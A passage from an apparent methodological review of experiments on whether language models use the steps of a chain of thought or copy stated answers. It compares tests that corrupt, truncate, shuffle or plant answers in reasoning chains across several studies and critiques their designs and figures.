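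Garcia concludes that the answer statement is necessary and sufficient for the effect of format on sensitivity. The statement was not necessary for accuracy, since Qwen 2.5-3B still solved 96% of the GSM8K problems after he replaced it. It was not sufficient either, since the model in the insertion test missed 43% of the Hard-v3 problems even though the correct answer was written at the end of the chain.

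### Whether this overturns the 2023 results

Garcia presents his GSM8K results a second time as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' protocol. The figures come from the same experiment (a 76-point loss with the answer statement and a 4-point loss without it), so the re-analysis adds no further evidence for the effect.

Garcia's experiment is also not a replication of the 2023 one. He notes that he used his own data and open-weight models because he had no access to the originals, but the procedure also differs. He corrupted a third of a fixed chain and counted correct answers. The 2023 experiment had the model write the rest of the chain itself after a single mistake, and measured how often its answer stayed the same. Because the model's new answer statement would normally agree with the mistaken steps, the 2023 experiment could not test what happens when the two conflict.

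The confound applies more directly to the experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains short. On the algebra questions, a shortened chain rarely led to the same answer as the full one until the last two sentences were in place. They took this as a sign that the model's answer was not fixed in advance. They may well be right, but the last sentence also names the chosen option, so some of the late agreement could come from the model reading the answer there. Removing that sentence from otherwise complete chains would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

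### Crossing the steps with the answer statement

Removing the answer statement shows how the model behaves without one, but not how much the statement affects the model's answer compared with the steps. To test this, Garcia combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer statements, using 300 GSM8K problems per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Answer statement | Accuracy, right steps | Accuracy, wrong steps | Gain from right steps (points) |
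|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Right | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Wrong | 40% | 2% | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Right | 100% | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 35.3% | 4.7% | 30.6 |

Garcia puts the effect of the steps at about 1 to 5 points and the effect of the answer statement at 56 to 94. His figure for the steps holds only when the answer statement is correct. When the statement is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. The statement's effect also depends on the steps. For Qwen 2.5-3B, changing the statement from wrong to correct adds 60 points if the steps are correct and 93 if they are wrong.

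Averaged over both conditions, the answer statement changes Qwen 2.5-3B's score by 76.5 percentage points and the steps change it by 21.5, a smaller but still substantial effect. Garcia had predicted that if the answer statement alone decided the outcome, both combinations with a wrong statement would score about the same, but they scored 40% and 2%. He acknowledges that right steps gave partial protection in the larger model, which repeated the wrong answer in 64.7% of trials with right steps and 92.0% with wrong ones.

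The gain is small in the rows with a right statement because Qwen 2.5-3B already scored 95% there with wrong steps. Right steps could add at most 5 points. Even a model that relied heavily on the steps whenever it lacked a trustworthy answer would show only a small effect in these rows.

But some of the 38-point gain may come from copying. Garcia created the conflict by changing only the answer statement, so the library chain would end with "With 12 back, there are 72. The answer is 45." A model that answers 72 may have worked through the steps, or it may have copied 72 from the last step. The version with wrong steps also lacks that 72, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the steps and any copy of the answer in them.

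Liu closed this gap by replacing the correct answer everywhere with the same wrong number, so that the library chain would end with "With 12 back, there are 51. The answer is 51." The earlier numbers stayed correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B then scored 7.6%, compared with 7.3% when all the numbers were wrong, so it gained almost nothing from the correct steps. This model is smaller than Garcia's, and the edits differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the 38 points came from copying, but copying could still explain some of them.

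Liu's edit introduces an error into the last step of his chain, since 60 books plus 12 do not make 51. This is unavoidable, because the result of the last step is the answer. An experimenter can separate the sentence that states the answer from all the steps, but she can separate the answer itself only from the steps before the last one.

### Cutting the chain before the answer

The remaining option is to supply a chain without an answer, right or wrong. Liu cut each chain just before the sentence where the correct answer first appeared, which left about 79% of the text. The library chain would stop at "After readers borrow 30, 60 remain", and the model would have to add the 12 returned books itself. He compared this with several other conditions, which he calls a causal ladder.

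| Supplied chain | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Every number wrong | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Cut before the answer, with a neutral closing sentence | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

The scores for chains with every number wrong differ a little from the earlier ones because Liu used a slightly smaller set of problems here.

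Qwen gained 29 points over no chain, so it was not solving the problems from the question alone. The cut chain did 32 points better than the chain with a wrong final number, although it contained less of the reasoning. This would not have happened if Qwen had been unable to use the steps at all. When the wrong number was present, Qwen gave it as its answer in 92% of trials.

A cut chain looks interrupted, unlike one that ends with a wrong number, so the model might calculate only when the text seems incomplete. Liu tested this by adding a neutral closing sentence, "The answer is determined by the steps above", to the cut chains. If that explanation were right, accuracy should have fallen back, but it rose to 46.1%. In Gemma it rose from 5.8% to 21.3%, so the abrupt ending had probably lowered that model's accuracy.

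The cut chain also provides the baseline missing from the copy contribution. With the right steps and no answer, Qwen scored 39.9%, so adding the right answer raised accuracy by about 60 points and adding a wrong one lowered it by about 32. Qwen had solved all of these problems when it wrote its own chains, but it could not finish most of them in a single pass from the point where Liu cut the chains.

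Liu says that copying "takes precedence" over calculating from the steps. He leaves open whether copying suppresses the calculation or the model still does the calculation but outputs the copied number. The scores can't distinguish the two, because the model gives the same wrong number either way.

### How much calculation remains after the cut

A model that finishes a truncated chain of thought may have little left to compute. Liu checked whether the model could have reached the answer by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers in the last remaining sentence. This was possible for 237 of the 308 problems used with Qwen. Qwen got 45.1% of those right, and 22.5% of the other 71. Liu classes the 71 as requiring several steps and takes the 22.5% score as a sign of some genuine multi-step derivation.

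He also writes that 74% to 77% of the problems the models recovered were one operation away, but those percentages describe all the problems in the test. Of the roughly 123 problems Qwen got right, about 87% were one operation away. So most of the evidence that Qwen can use the steps comes from problems where one calculation was enough.

The multi-step group may also include problems that need only one more step. After the cut, the library chain ends with "After readers borrow 30, 60 remain." No single operation on 30 and 60 gives 72, so Liu's rule would class the problem as multi-step. But the model only has to add 12, which is given in the question, to 60. Some of the 71 problems are probably like this. The test therefore shows that Qwen can often complete a calculation that is almost finished, but not that it can carry out several missing steps during the readout.

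The cut chain may understate the model's ability. Liu describes it as having no trailing number, but the library chain would still end with 60. A model that copies the last number it sees would answer 60 and get the problem wrong, even if it could have done the addition. Copying would rarely overstate the model's ability, because the new last number equaled the correct answer in only 5 of the 308 problems.

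Garcia ran a simpler version of this test with Qwen 2.5-3B. When he deleted the answer line from 200 GSM8K chains, the model scored 58%, compared with 6% from the question alone. When he added a strongly worded wrong answer, the model followed it in 87% of trials. He concludes that the model can calculate from the steps but defers to a stated answer. The 87% supports the claim about deferring, but the 58% is weaker support for the claim about calculating, because deleting the answer line usually leaves the same number in the last calculation.

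Garcia also gave the model longer and longer pieces of a correct chain, and this test has the same difficulty as his test on the model's own unfinished chains. Accuracy rose from 5% after one step to 27% after two, 53% after three, 77% after four and 99% with the whole chain. Liu avoided the difficulty by cutting the chain at the first appearance of the answer.

### Causes that hide each other

All these experiments face the same logical problem. In the library chain, the model can reach 72 by copying the number or by working it out from the steps. If either is enough, the answer stays the same when only one is removed. An experimenter who corrupts only the steps will then conclude that they don't matter, and one who removes only the written answer may conclude the same about that.

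In Liu's first test, for example, correct steps added nothing for Qwen2.5-1.5B as long as the right answer was in the chain. A model that can't use the steps would give the same result as one that uses them only when it has no answer to copy. The cut chains were needed to show that Qwen has some ability to use the steps. How much the steps matter therefore depends on what answer the chain gives. In Qwen, they add nothing when the chain gives the right answer, 0.3 points when it gives a wrong one, and perhaps as much as 29 points when it gives none.

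Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to account for this problem in their measure. In a blog post about the work, they distinguish "and" steps, which lead to the answer only together with the steps before them, from "or" steps, which can produce it independently. A step that checks an earlier result is often an "or" step. Corrupting it may not change the answer, because the earlier result is still there, and a test that relied only on corrupting the step would then wrongly classify it as unused.

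Their measure, the True-Thinking Score, therefore tests each step twice. The researchers add small random amounts to the numbers in the step and record how far the probability of the model's original final answer changes. They do this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps corrupted|).

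Suppose the library chain contained the check "90 − 30 + 12 = 72". Altering the check might lower the probability of 72 only from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.80 to 0.10 when they are corrupted. The score would be the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.70) = 0.36, whereas a test with intact steps alone would give 0.02.

This accounts for cases where an earlier step can replace the one being tested. The researchers also ask for the answer immediately after the step, leaving out everything that follows, so a later statement of the answer can't hide the step's effect. But the score can't show whether the model calculated the answer or copied it. The check contains the number 72, so a model that copied it would produce the same high score. The sentence "The answer is 72" could also score highly and count as "true thinking". Zhao and colleagues found that later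 steps have higher scores on average, but copying could also produce this pattern if later steps contain the answer more often.

Low scores are ambiguous too. If the model must answer right after "Six shelves of 15 hold 90 books", the answer 72 may be unlikely whether the sentence gives 90 or 91. The step would then score close to zero, although the model may have needed the 90 to write the rest of the chain. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those of Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. These models are much larger than those Liu or Garcia tested, but the scores show only that a step had little immediate effect on the readout. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy largely survived when they deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps. The models could still have copied the answer, if the remaining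 half included the step that gave it.

Besides the question-only check, Garcia recommends that experimenters who corrupt chains record where the chains state the answer, corrupt the first, middle and last parts separately, and report all the results. For chains that end with an answer statement, he suggests repeating the whole procedure without that statement. This procedure would catch the error that his GSM8K results illustrate. But because it corrupts one part at a time, it can miss steps that substitute for one another, as they seem to have done when Qwen 2.5-3B scored about 90% or more whichever third was corrupted. Corrupting several parts together would test for such substitution.

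A complete design would combine right and wrong steps with a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Liu's conditions cover every combination except a cut chain with wrong numbers, such as "Six shelves of 19 hold 63 books. After readers borrow 39, 78 remain." Without it, the experiment can't show that correct intermediate results caused all of Qwen's 29-point gain from the cut chain. The chain's wording also indicates the type of problem and which operations to use, which may help even when the numbers are wrong.

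## Test answer words, topic and word order as explanations

It is hard to measure how much a chain's wording helps on arithmetic problems, because the chain usually also contains a number that the model can copy. Wang and Wei worked mainly with multiple-choice questions and tested how much of a chain's benefit remains when its words are out of order.

### The design and one run

One model, the generator, writes a complete chain for each question. The researchers then place this chain, intact or edited, in a probe model's turn and ask the probe for the final answer. In some pairings, the same model was both generator and probe. Its accuracy was close to what it scored when it wrote the chain and answer in a single response, so supplying the chain did little in itself to reduce accuracy.

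Wang and Wei paired models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families in eight ways, which they call configurations A to H. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, with up to ten options), LogiQA (logic) and MedQA (medical exams). For each condition they pooled three random samples of 500 questions, which gave 1,500 answers.

They shuffled the chains at several levels. Sentence shuffling reorders the sentences but leaves each one intact, while word shuffling puts all the words of the chain in random order. For intermediate levels, they cut the chain into consecutive blocks of n words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the word order within each. With n = 3, the library chain breaks into pieces such as "Six shelves of", "15 hold 90" and "borrow 30, 60".

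The results for configuration D on MMLU-Pro show the general pattern. The last column applies Liu's retention formula to the scores.

| What the probe receives | Accuracy | Share of the chain's benefit retained |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% | 0% |
| Words shuffled | 69.6% | 57% |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | 75.9% | 76% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 83% |
| Five-word blocks shuffled | 81.3% | 92% |
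| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 98% |
| Intact chain | 84.2% | 100% |

Jumbling the words in the chain preserved more than half of the benefit, and changing the order of the sentences had little effect. The probe may still have used the relations between sentences, because a model may be able to connect a premise with its conclusion in either order.

### The gap-recovery formula

To measure how much local word order adds, Wang and Wei place each score on a scale that runs from shuffled words (0) to shuffled sentences (1):

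GR(n) = (accuracy with n-word blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words).

For three-word blocks in the run above, this is (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7/13.9, or 0.63. Two-word blocks give 6.3/13.9, or 0.45. The researchers call the smallest block size that reaches 0.5 the critical window. It is three words in this run. On MMLU-Pro, the critical window was two or three words in all eight configurations.

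The formula gives only a proportion, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. That size matters in four other runs. MATH-Hard is a set of difficult competition problems without answer options.

| Questions and configuration | No chain | Words shuffled | Three-word blocks | Sentences shuffled | Intact chain | GR(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, H | 28.0% | 50.5% | 67.4% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 0.57 |
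| MedQA, B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 0.50 |
| MATH-Hard, A | 12.0% | 33.3% | 57.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 0.69 |
| MATH-Hard, H | 7.3% | 28.3% | 43.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 0.30 |

In the MedQA run, the whole gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences is 0.6 points, or about nine questions out of 1,500. Two-word blocks score 0.83 on the scale and three-word blocks 0.50, although the longer blocks preserve more of the text. The two-word critical window in this run is therefore mostly noise.

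On MATH-Hard, the gap is large and words alone help less. Shuffled words retained 36% of the chain's benefit in configuration A and 30% in H, compared with 57% in the example run. Half of the configurations had a critical window of five words, though the researchers did not test a window of four. They suggest that mathematical evidence depends on combinations of quantities, operators and intermediate expressions, which span more words.

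### Word order or words that belong together

Wang and Wei propose that the chain helps at readout mainly through the words it contains and which of them stand close together, an explanation they call local co-occurrence activation. Results from their blocks can't show whether closeness or order matters, because a three-word block restores both.

An experiment in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* comes closer to separating them. Three models of 32 to 671 billion parameters answered 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using edited versions of their own chains. In one condition, the researchers shuffled the words within each line and then shuffled the lines, which kept words from the same line together. In another, they shuffled words across the whole chain.

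| Model | No chain | All words shuffled | Words shuffled within lines, lines shuffled | Intact chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 35.9% | 48.0% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 55.6% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 47.0% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 78.8% |

Keeping words in the same line added 7 to 9 points in all three models, even though the order within the line was random. Each score has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so no single difference is conclusive on its own, but all three are in the same direction. On these questions, much of the loss from shuffling words seems to come from separating words that were close together. But a line may be a short statement or a long paragraph, so the result doesn't show how close the words have to be.

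### Answer statements and the end of the chain

A probe could score well on shuffled sentences by finding a sentence such as "The answer is C". To test this, Wang and Wei used a program to delete all such sentences, which made up roughly 3% to 11% of the words, depending on the question set. In configuration C, deleting them made no statistically detectable difference on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, but a detectable difference of about half a point on LogiQA. The pattern was the same when they also shuffled the sentences.

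Most of the chain's benefit in this configuration therefore doesn't depend on explicit statements of the answer. But the probe here already got 58.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions right without a chain. Configuration H would provide a harder test, because its probe scored 28.0% alone and 82.9% with a chain, so it could gain much more from copying the generator's conclusion.

The comparison also doesn't show why three-word blocks produce a gain. They may help by keeping some answer statements intact. If the blocks begin at random points, a three-word phrase such as "Answer is C" stays intact in a third of cases with three-word blocks and in three fifths with five-word blocks. Other sentences may make the statement redundant in an intact chain, but among shuffled words it could be the clearest evidence available. An experimenter could exclude this explanation by deleting the answer statements before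 comparing shuffled words with shuffled blocks. The same check would be useful on MATH-Hard, where longer blocks are more likely to preserve a statement of the numerical answer.

A program that searches for set phrases can miss a conclusion worded differently, such as "only the third option fits". Wang and Wei therefore also removed longer and longer pieces from the end of the chain. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line. They conclude that the useful evidence is spread through the chain, because removing a decisive final passage should have caused a sharp drop.

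The result makes it unlikely that the last sentence or two provide most of the benefit in every chain. But the curve is an average over many questions. It would also fall smoothly if each chain had one decisive sentence that came early in some chains and late in others, because each question would show a sharp drop at a different point. Following individual questions as the chain gets shorter would show whether each one declines gradually or drops sharply.

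### Words from the answer options

The probe might also pick the option whose words appear in the chain, even if no sentence endorses it. Wang and Wei tested this by deleting the words that the chain shared with the correct option, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Deleting direct references to the options did not remove the chain's benefit either, nor did masking 30% or 50% of the content words at random. Random masking helps show how much accuracy falls when the chain loses content words, whether or not they point to the answer.

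Each of these deletions leaves other clues in place. If the chain describes the correct option in different words and also names its letter, deleting one clue may not change the answer because the model can still use the other. The same can happen with arithmetic steps. A stricter test would remove the shared words, the option letters and the answer statements together.

Swapping the words is a more informative test because the two explanations predict different answers. The researchers replaced words from the correct option with words from a randomly chosen wrong one. A probe that only matched words to options should then choose that wrong option. Accuracy fell further than after deletion, but the probe chose that option only about 6% to 8% of the time.

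Simple word matching fails too often to be the main mechanism, but 6% to 8% is not necessarily negligible. A model that gets 84% of ten-option questions right divides its 16% of errors among nine wrong options, so it picks each one less than 2% of the time on average. The swap may therefore have made the model several times more likely to pick the wrong option. The rest of the chain still supported the correct option, and may even have included its letter if the swap left the option letters alone. The low rate shows that the swapped words rarely outweighed all the other evidence.

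### Text on the same topic

A long passage on the right topic might help a model recall what it knows, even if the passage contains no reasoning. To test this, Wang and Wei replaced the chains with Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic. They found the passages with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The passages produced almost no gain.

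This rules out the idea that any text of that length on the topic would do. It is a weaker test of whether reasoning makes the difference, because a retrieved passage differs from a chain in relevance, style and whether it contains a verdict, all at once. The generator had read the question and its options before it wrote the chain, so it could select the relevant facts, compare the options and favour one. A Wikipedia article on the same disease may not contain the symptom that decides a MedQA question.

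*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* includes a control with the opposite weakness. It replaced each word with one drawn at random in proportion to how often it occurred in the reasoning, which keeps the vocabulary of reasoning but not the particular text. The three models scored 22.2%, 38.9% and 47.5% on the science questions. Only DeepSeek did better than it had without a chain, by half a point. The same edit reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.3% on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. If the random words had come only from the chain for the same problem, they would often have included its answer, so these scores suggest that the words came from a wider pool.

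Topical prose and the vocabulary of reasoning each seem to help little by themselves. But neither control rules out that any text written for the particular question would help, whether or not its reasoning is sound. An experimenter could test this by asking the generator for background facts relevant to the question and telling it not to compare the options. Giving the probe a chain of thought that argues confidently for a wrong option would show how far the probe follows the generator's answer.

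### Shuffling the question instead

Wang and Wei shuffled the question in the same way as the chain and found that the probe then needed much longer blocks to recover. The models therefore do not tolerate shuffled three-word blocks in all text. If they did, their tolerance of scrambled chains would be weak evidence about chains in particular.

The comparison still doesn't show that reasoning text is special. A question is short and usually gives each fact once, so scrambling "Readers borrow 30 books and bring back 12" makes it unclear which number was borrowed. A chain is longer and often repeats its main points, so a few surviving phrases may be enough. The intact question also helps the probe interpret a scrambled chain, but the probe has no comparable help when the question itself is scrambled. A better comparison would keep the question intact and shuffle blocks of another long, useful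 text, such as a textbook passage that contains the answer.

Wang and Wei suggest why short blocks are enough for chains. After deleting the answer statements, they marked each content word that also occurred in the question or the correct option. On MMLU-Pro and MedQA, 64% to 70% of the marked material lay in spans of at most three words, while on LogiQA the spans were longer and more scattered. This describes where the overlapping words occur, but doesn't show that the probe used them. Some of the marked words come from the question, which the probe can read anyway. Wang and Wei also patched activations to study the same local effect.

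### Why removing the answer statement matters so little here

Deleting the answer statement hardly affected these probes, whereas small models doing arithmetic often repeat a wrong answer planted at the end of the chain. These findings are compatible because deletion tests whether the model needs the statement, while planting a wrong answer tests whether the model follows the statement when it conflicts with the steps.

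Garcia found that deleting the answer statement had little effect on Qwen 2.5-3B on GSM8K, but that the model followed a planted wrong answer statement in more than half of trials. A deletion test alone would make the model look as independent of answer statements as the probes on MMLU-Pro.

How much a chain reveals before it states the answer also depends on the task. A multiple-choice chain can rule out the other options, and a model given part of the chain can then choose from those that remain. If an arithmetic chain stops before the result, the model has to calculate the missing number. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of task using the same models. Three models wrote chains, and four weaker ones, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, received them in ten cumulative instalments and had to answer immediately after each. The researchers recorded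 when a receiver first answered correctly and when the chain first stated the correct answer.

On AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after the instalment that stated the answer, while on MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before it. The same receivers took both tests, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. But the MMLU-Pro figure probably overstates how much the receivers used the early steps. Some could answer questions without the chain, and with several attempts per question, a lucky guess can count as the first correct answer. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so a lucky guess is very unlikely there.

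The receivers could rarely turn an unfinished AIME chain into an answer immediately, but the early steps were still useful when the receivers had room to continue the reasoning. In that condition, Cheng and colleagues found that 88.1% of first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer.

A larger model may be able to do more at readout. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's chains, and the model's AIME score fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. It scored 4.0% with no chain, so it kept about 79% of the chain's benefit without a visible answer. But masking leaves much more of the work in place than cutting the chain short does. In one published example, the answer is the sum of 21 and 49, and the masked chain still contains both numbers, so the model only has to add them.

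Liu's results on multiple-choice logic suggest that the models also contribute to the difference. He expected shuffling to do more harm when there was no number to copy. On logical deduction problems with three options, Qwen2.5-1.5B retained 44% of the chain's benefit after he shuffled the steps, and Llama-3.2-1B retained 21%. The probes in Wang and Wei's study lost very little when the sentences were shuffled, even on LogiQA, so a copyable number can't be the only reason a model tolerates shuffling. Both the models and the logic problems differ between the studies, so the comparison doesn't show which made the smaller models more sensitive.

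To test whether a model follows a stated answer that conflicts with the reasoning, an experimenter could take a chain that supports option C on a multiple-choice question, delete its answer statements and add "The answer is B" at the end. The word swap comes closest to this test, but it changes words throughout the chain and doesn't add a sentence saying that B is the answer.

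## Test whether the answer is chosen by meaning or by place

If an experimenter adds "Therefore, the answer is 45" to the intact library chain, a model that retrieves the answer by meaning should still answer 72, while one that copies it by place should answer 45.

A third possibility is smooth recency, in which each piece of text counts for slightly more than the piece before it. A late 45 could then beat an earlier 72 even though the last place has no special status. The experimenter can test this by moving the correct answer to different points in the chain. Under smooth recency, accuracy should rise steadily as the answer moves later. If only the last place counts, accuracy should stay low and then jump when the answer reaches the end. If the model retrieves by meaning, accuracy should change little.

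Planting a number tests only whether the model keeps the correct value. A model that picks whatever number is labeled as the answer in the text would also give 45, so separate controls have to test the effect of the wording.

### Adding a wrong number after the right one

Liu used GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B (335 problems) and Llama-3.2-1B (227) had solved. He kept the step containing the answer last, shuffled the other steps, and inserted a sentence between the answer step and the answer delimiter. In two conditions, the sentence gave a wrong number, either one away from the correct answer (71 or 73 in the library problem) or a random number with as many digits as the correct answer (such as 45). In the controls, the sentence either had no number or repeated the correct answer.

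| Added sentence | Qwen: correct | Qwen: planted number | Llama: correct | Llama: planted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 98.2% | – |
| No number in it | 78.2% | – | 97.8% | – |
| Correct answer again | 100% | – | 99.6% | – |
| Wrong by one | 5.1% | 94.9% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| Random wrong number | 11.9% | 88.1% | 12.3% | 87.2% |

Before the test, Liu decided to reject retrieval of the correct answer as the main mechanism if a model repeated the planted number in more than 70% of trials. Both models far exceeded 70%, and any threshold from 50% to 85% would have led to the same conclusion.

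The controls show that an extra sentence does not simply confuse the models. Repeating the correct answer did no harm. The sentence without a number lowered Qwen's score by 22 points, so this model is sensitive to any text between the answer and the delimiter. But confusion would produce a variety of wrong answers, and nearly all the wrong answers here were the planted number.

Both models repeated the planted number about 7 points more often when it was wrong by one than when it was random. If place alone decided the answer, the number's value would make no difference, so the value has some effect. Shuffling the steps may also have made the correct reasoning harder to follow, in which case the test overstates how easily a planted number overrides a chain in its normal order.

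The 70% rule also works in only one direction, because a rate above 70% is evidence against retrieval of the correct answer, but a lower rate doesn't establish retrieval. A model that repeated the planted number half the time would count as unaffected under the rule, even though the number had changed half its answers.

Gemma-2-2B, which Liu left out of this comparison, scored 58.6% before he planted anything. On the 196 problems that passed his check of the unaltered format, it repeated 19.4% of the planted numbers that were off by one and 11.7% of the random ones. He says Gemma has a strong "content gate", meaning it tends to reject wrong planted numbers.

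The gate seems to depend on the correct number appearing in the chain. In the test where he replaced every instance of the correct answer with a wrong number, Gemma gave the wrong number in 57.4% of 312 trials. That is close to its 60.4% accuracy with intact chains, so it probably gave the wrong number on most of the problems it could otherwise solve in this format. The earlier steps were correct in both tests. Gemma could apparently recognise 72 when it appeared in the chain, but rarely worked it out from the steps otherwise.

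### Planting a subtotal

In another version, Liu planted a number that the chain had already used as an intermediate result. In the library problem, this would be 60, the number of books left after the borrowing. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the planted number in 86% of 200 trials. Llama-3.2-1B repeated it in 25% and gave the correct answer in 74.5%.

Liu suggests that Llama usually copies by position but also has a weak filter against repeated numbers. The control with the correct answer doesn't fit this well, because Llama scored 99.6% when the chain repeated the correct number. If the filter blocks a repeated 60 but not a repeated 72, it must respond to something besides repetition, perhaps each number's role in the calculation.

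He also argues that positional copying still dominates in Llama because 25% is far above its usual error rate of about 1%. That comparison shows that the planted subtotal had an effect, but not that copying dominates, since the model chose the correct answer three times as often as the last number. By Liu's own 70% rule, Llama copies new numbers by place, but usually not subtotals.

### Larger models and reasoning training

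In Liu's tests, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly did not repeat the planted number. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it in 9.5% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on whether the number was close to the answer or random. He tested only these two models at that size and treats the results as preliminary.

These models still depended heavily on the correct answer, with copy contributions of 94 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 80 in Llama-3.1-8B. So a model can have a large copy contribution and still reject most planted numbers.

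This affects Liu's conclusion about DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning chains of a much larger one. Liu says the positional shortcut persists in this model and cites a copy contribution of 92.8 points, but that measure cannot distinguish place from meaning. In the distractor test, which is more relevant, the model repeated the planted number in 70.6% of 180 trials (95% interval 63.6% to 76.8%), so it is unclear whether the true rate exceeds the threshold. The model still followed the wrong number in most trials, though somewhat less often than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

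### Replacing the right answer with a wrong one

Garcia gave ten models correct steps but replaced the right answer statement at the end with a wrong one. Some runs stated the wrong answer plainly, as in "The answer is 45", and others used a more forceful sentence. The followed-wrong rate is the share of trials in which the model gave the planted wrong answer.

| Model | Wording | Problems | Correct | Followed-wrong rate |
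|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Described both ways | 500 | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Forceful | 200 | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Plain | 100 | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Forceful | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Plain | 100 | 2% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | Forceful | 500 | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | Forceful | 100 | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Plain | 100 | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Forceful | 200 | Not reported | 17.5% |
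| Phi-4 (14B) | Plain | 100 | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | Forceful | 200 | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Plain | 100 | 94% | 1% |

Garcia concludes that the effect declines steadily with size. The best evidence is the Qwen 2.5 family with the plain wording, where the rate falls from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. There is no similar drop between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two models' rates are close with the plain wording (63% and 59%), and with the forceful wording the smaller model followed the wrong answer less often (87% against 100%).

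The Qwen3 results complicate the trend further. Within that family, the rate falls with size, from 73% to 48%. But Qwen3-14B followed the wrong answer almost three times as often as Qwen 2.5-14B, a model of roughly the same size, on the same kind of test. With the plain wording, Phi-4 had five times the rate of Qwen 2.5-14B. Across these tests, models with about 14 billion parameters followed the planted number in anywhere from one trial in twenty to nearly half, so size alone is not enough to predict the rate.

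Training also seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from a stronger model's reasoning, yet it followed the wrong answer in 98% of trials, compared with 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B under the same wording. Garcia calls this comparison exploratory because the two models also differ in the rest of their training. The result does not support the idea that learning from longer reasoning makes a model check a stated answer.

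Qwen 2.5-32B's ability to answer directly from the question does not explain why it rarely followed the wrong answer. Garcia looked separately at the 70 problems that the model could not answer without a chain of thought. The model followed the wrong answer on 1.4% of these and got 92.9% right.

Phi-3-mini's 47% is harder to interpret, probably because of the same format or scoring problem as in its other GSM8K results. When the chain stated the right answer, the model gave that number in only 33% of trials.

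### Why one model gave opposite results

Both researchers tested the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on GSM8K problems. The model followed the planted number in 9.5% of trials in Liu's test and in 59% or 100% of trials in Garcia's. With the forceful wording, it never gave the correct answer. The model could seem resistant to planted answers or not resistant at all, depending on which result someone read.

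One likely reason is that the two edits leave the model with different alternatives:

- A number added after the right answer: "With 12 back, there are 72. The answer is 72. Therefore, the answer is 45."
- A number substituted for the right answer: "With 12 back, there are 72. The answer is 45."

In the first chain, the model can choose between two answer statements. In the second, only one number is labeled as the answer, and the model has to take 72 from a calculation step. A model that picks the right statement when both are present may still use the wrong one when it is the only one there.

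Gemma repeated 12% to 19% of the numbers that Liu added but 57% of those he substituted, which fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B showed no such difference. They repeated 87% to 95% of the numbers he added, and 92% and 91% of those he substituted. The type of edit should matter only for a model that can tell the right answer from the wrong one, as Qwen2.5-7B seems able to do.

This is still an inference from other models, because Liu does not report a substitution test for Qwen2.5-7B. His substitution was also more severe than Garcia's, because it removed every instance of the correct answer, including the 72 in the last step. Gemma's answer might have changed less often if that 72 had remained.

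The type of edit also can't explain the whole difference. Garcia substituted the answer in both of his tests, but a change to more forceful wording coincided with a rise from 59% to 100%. The 100% includes answers that matched except for a stray minus sign, and without them the rate is 30%. The two researchers also used different prompts and selected problems differently.

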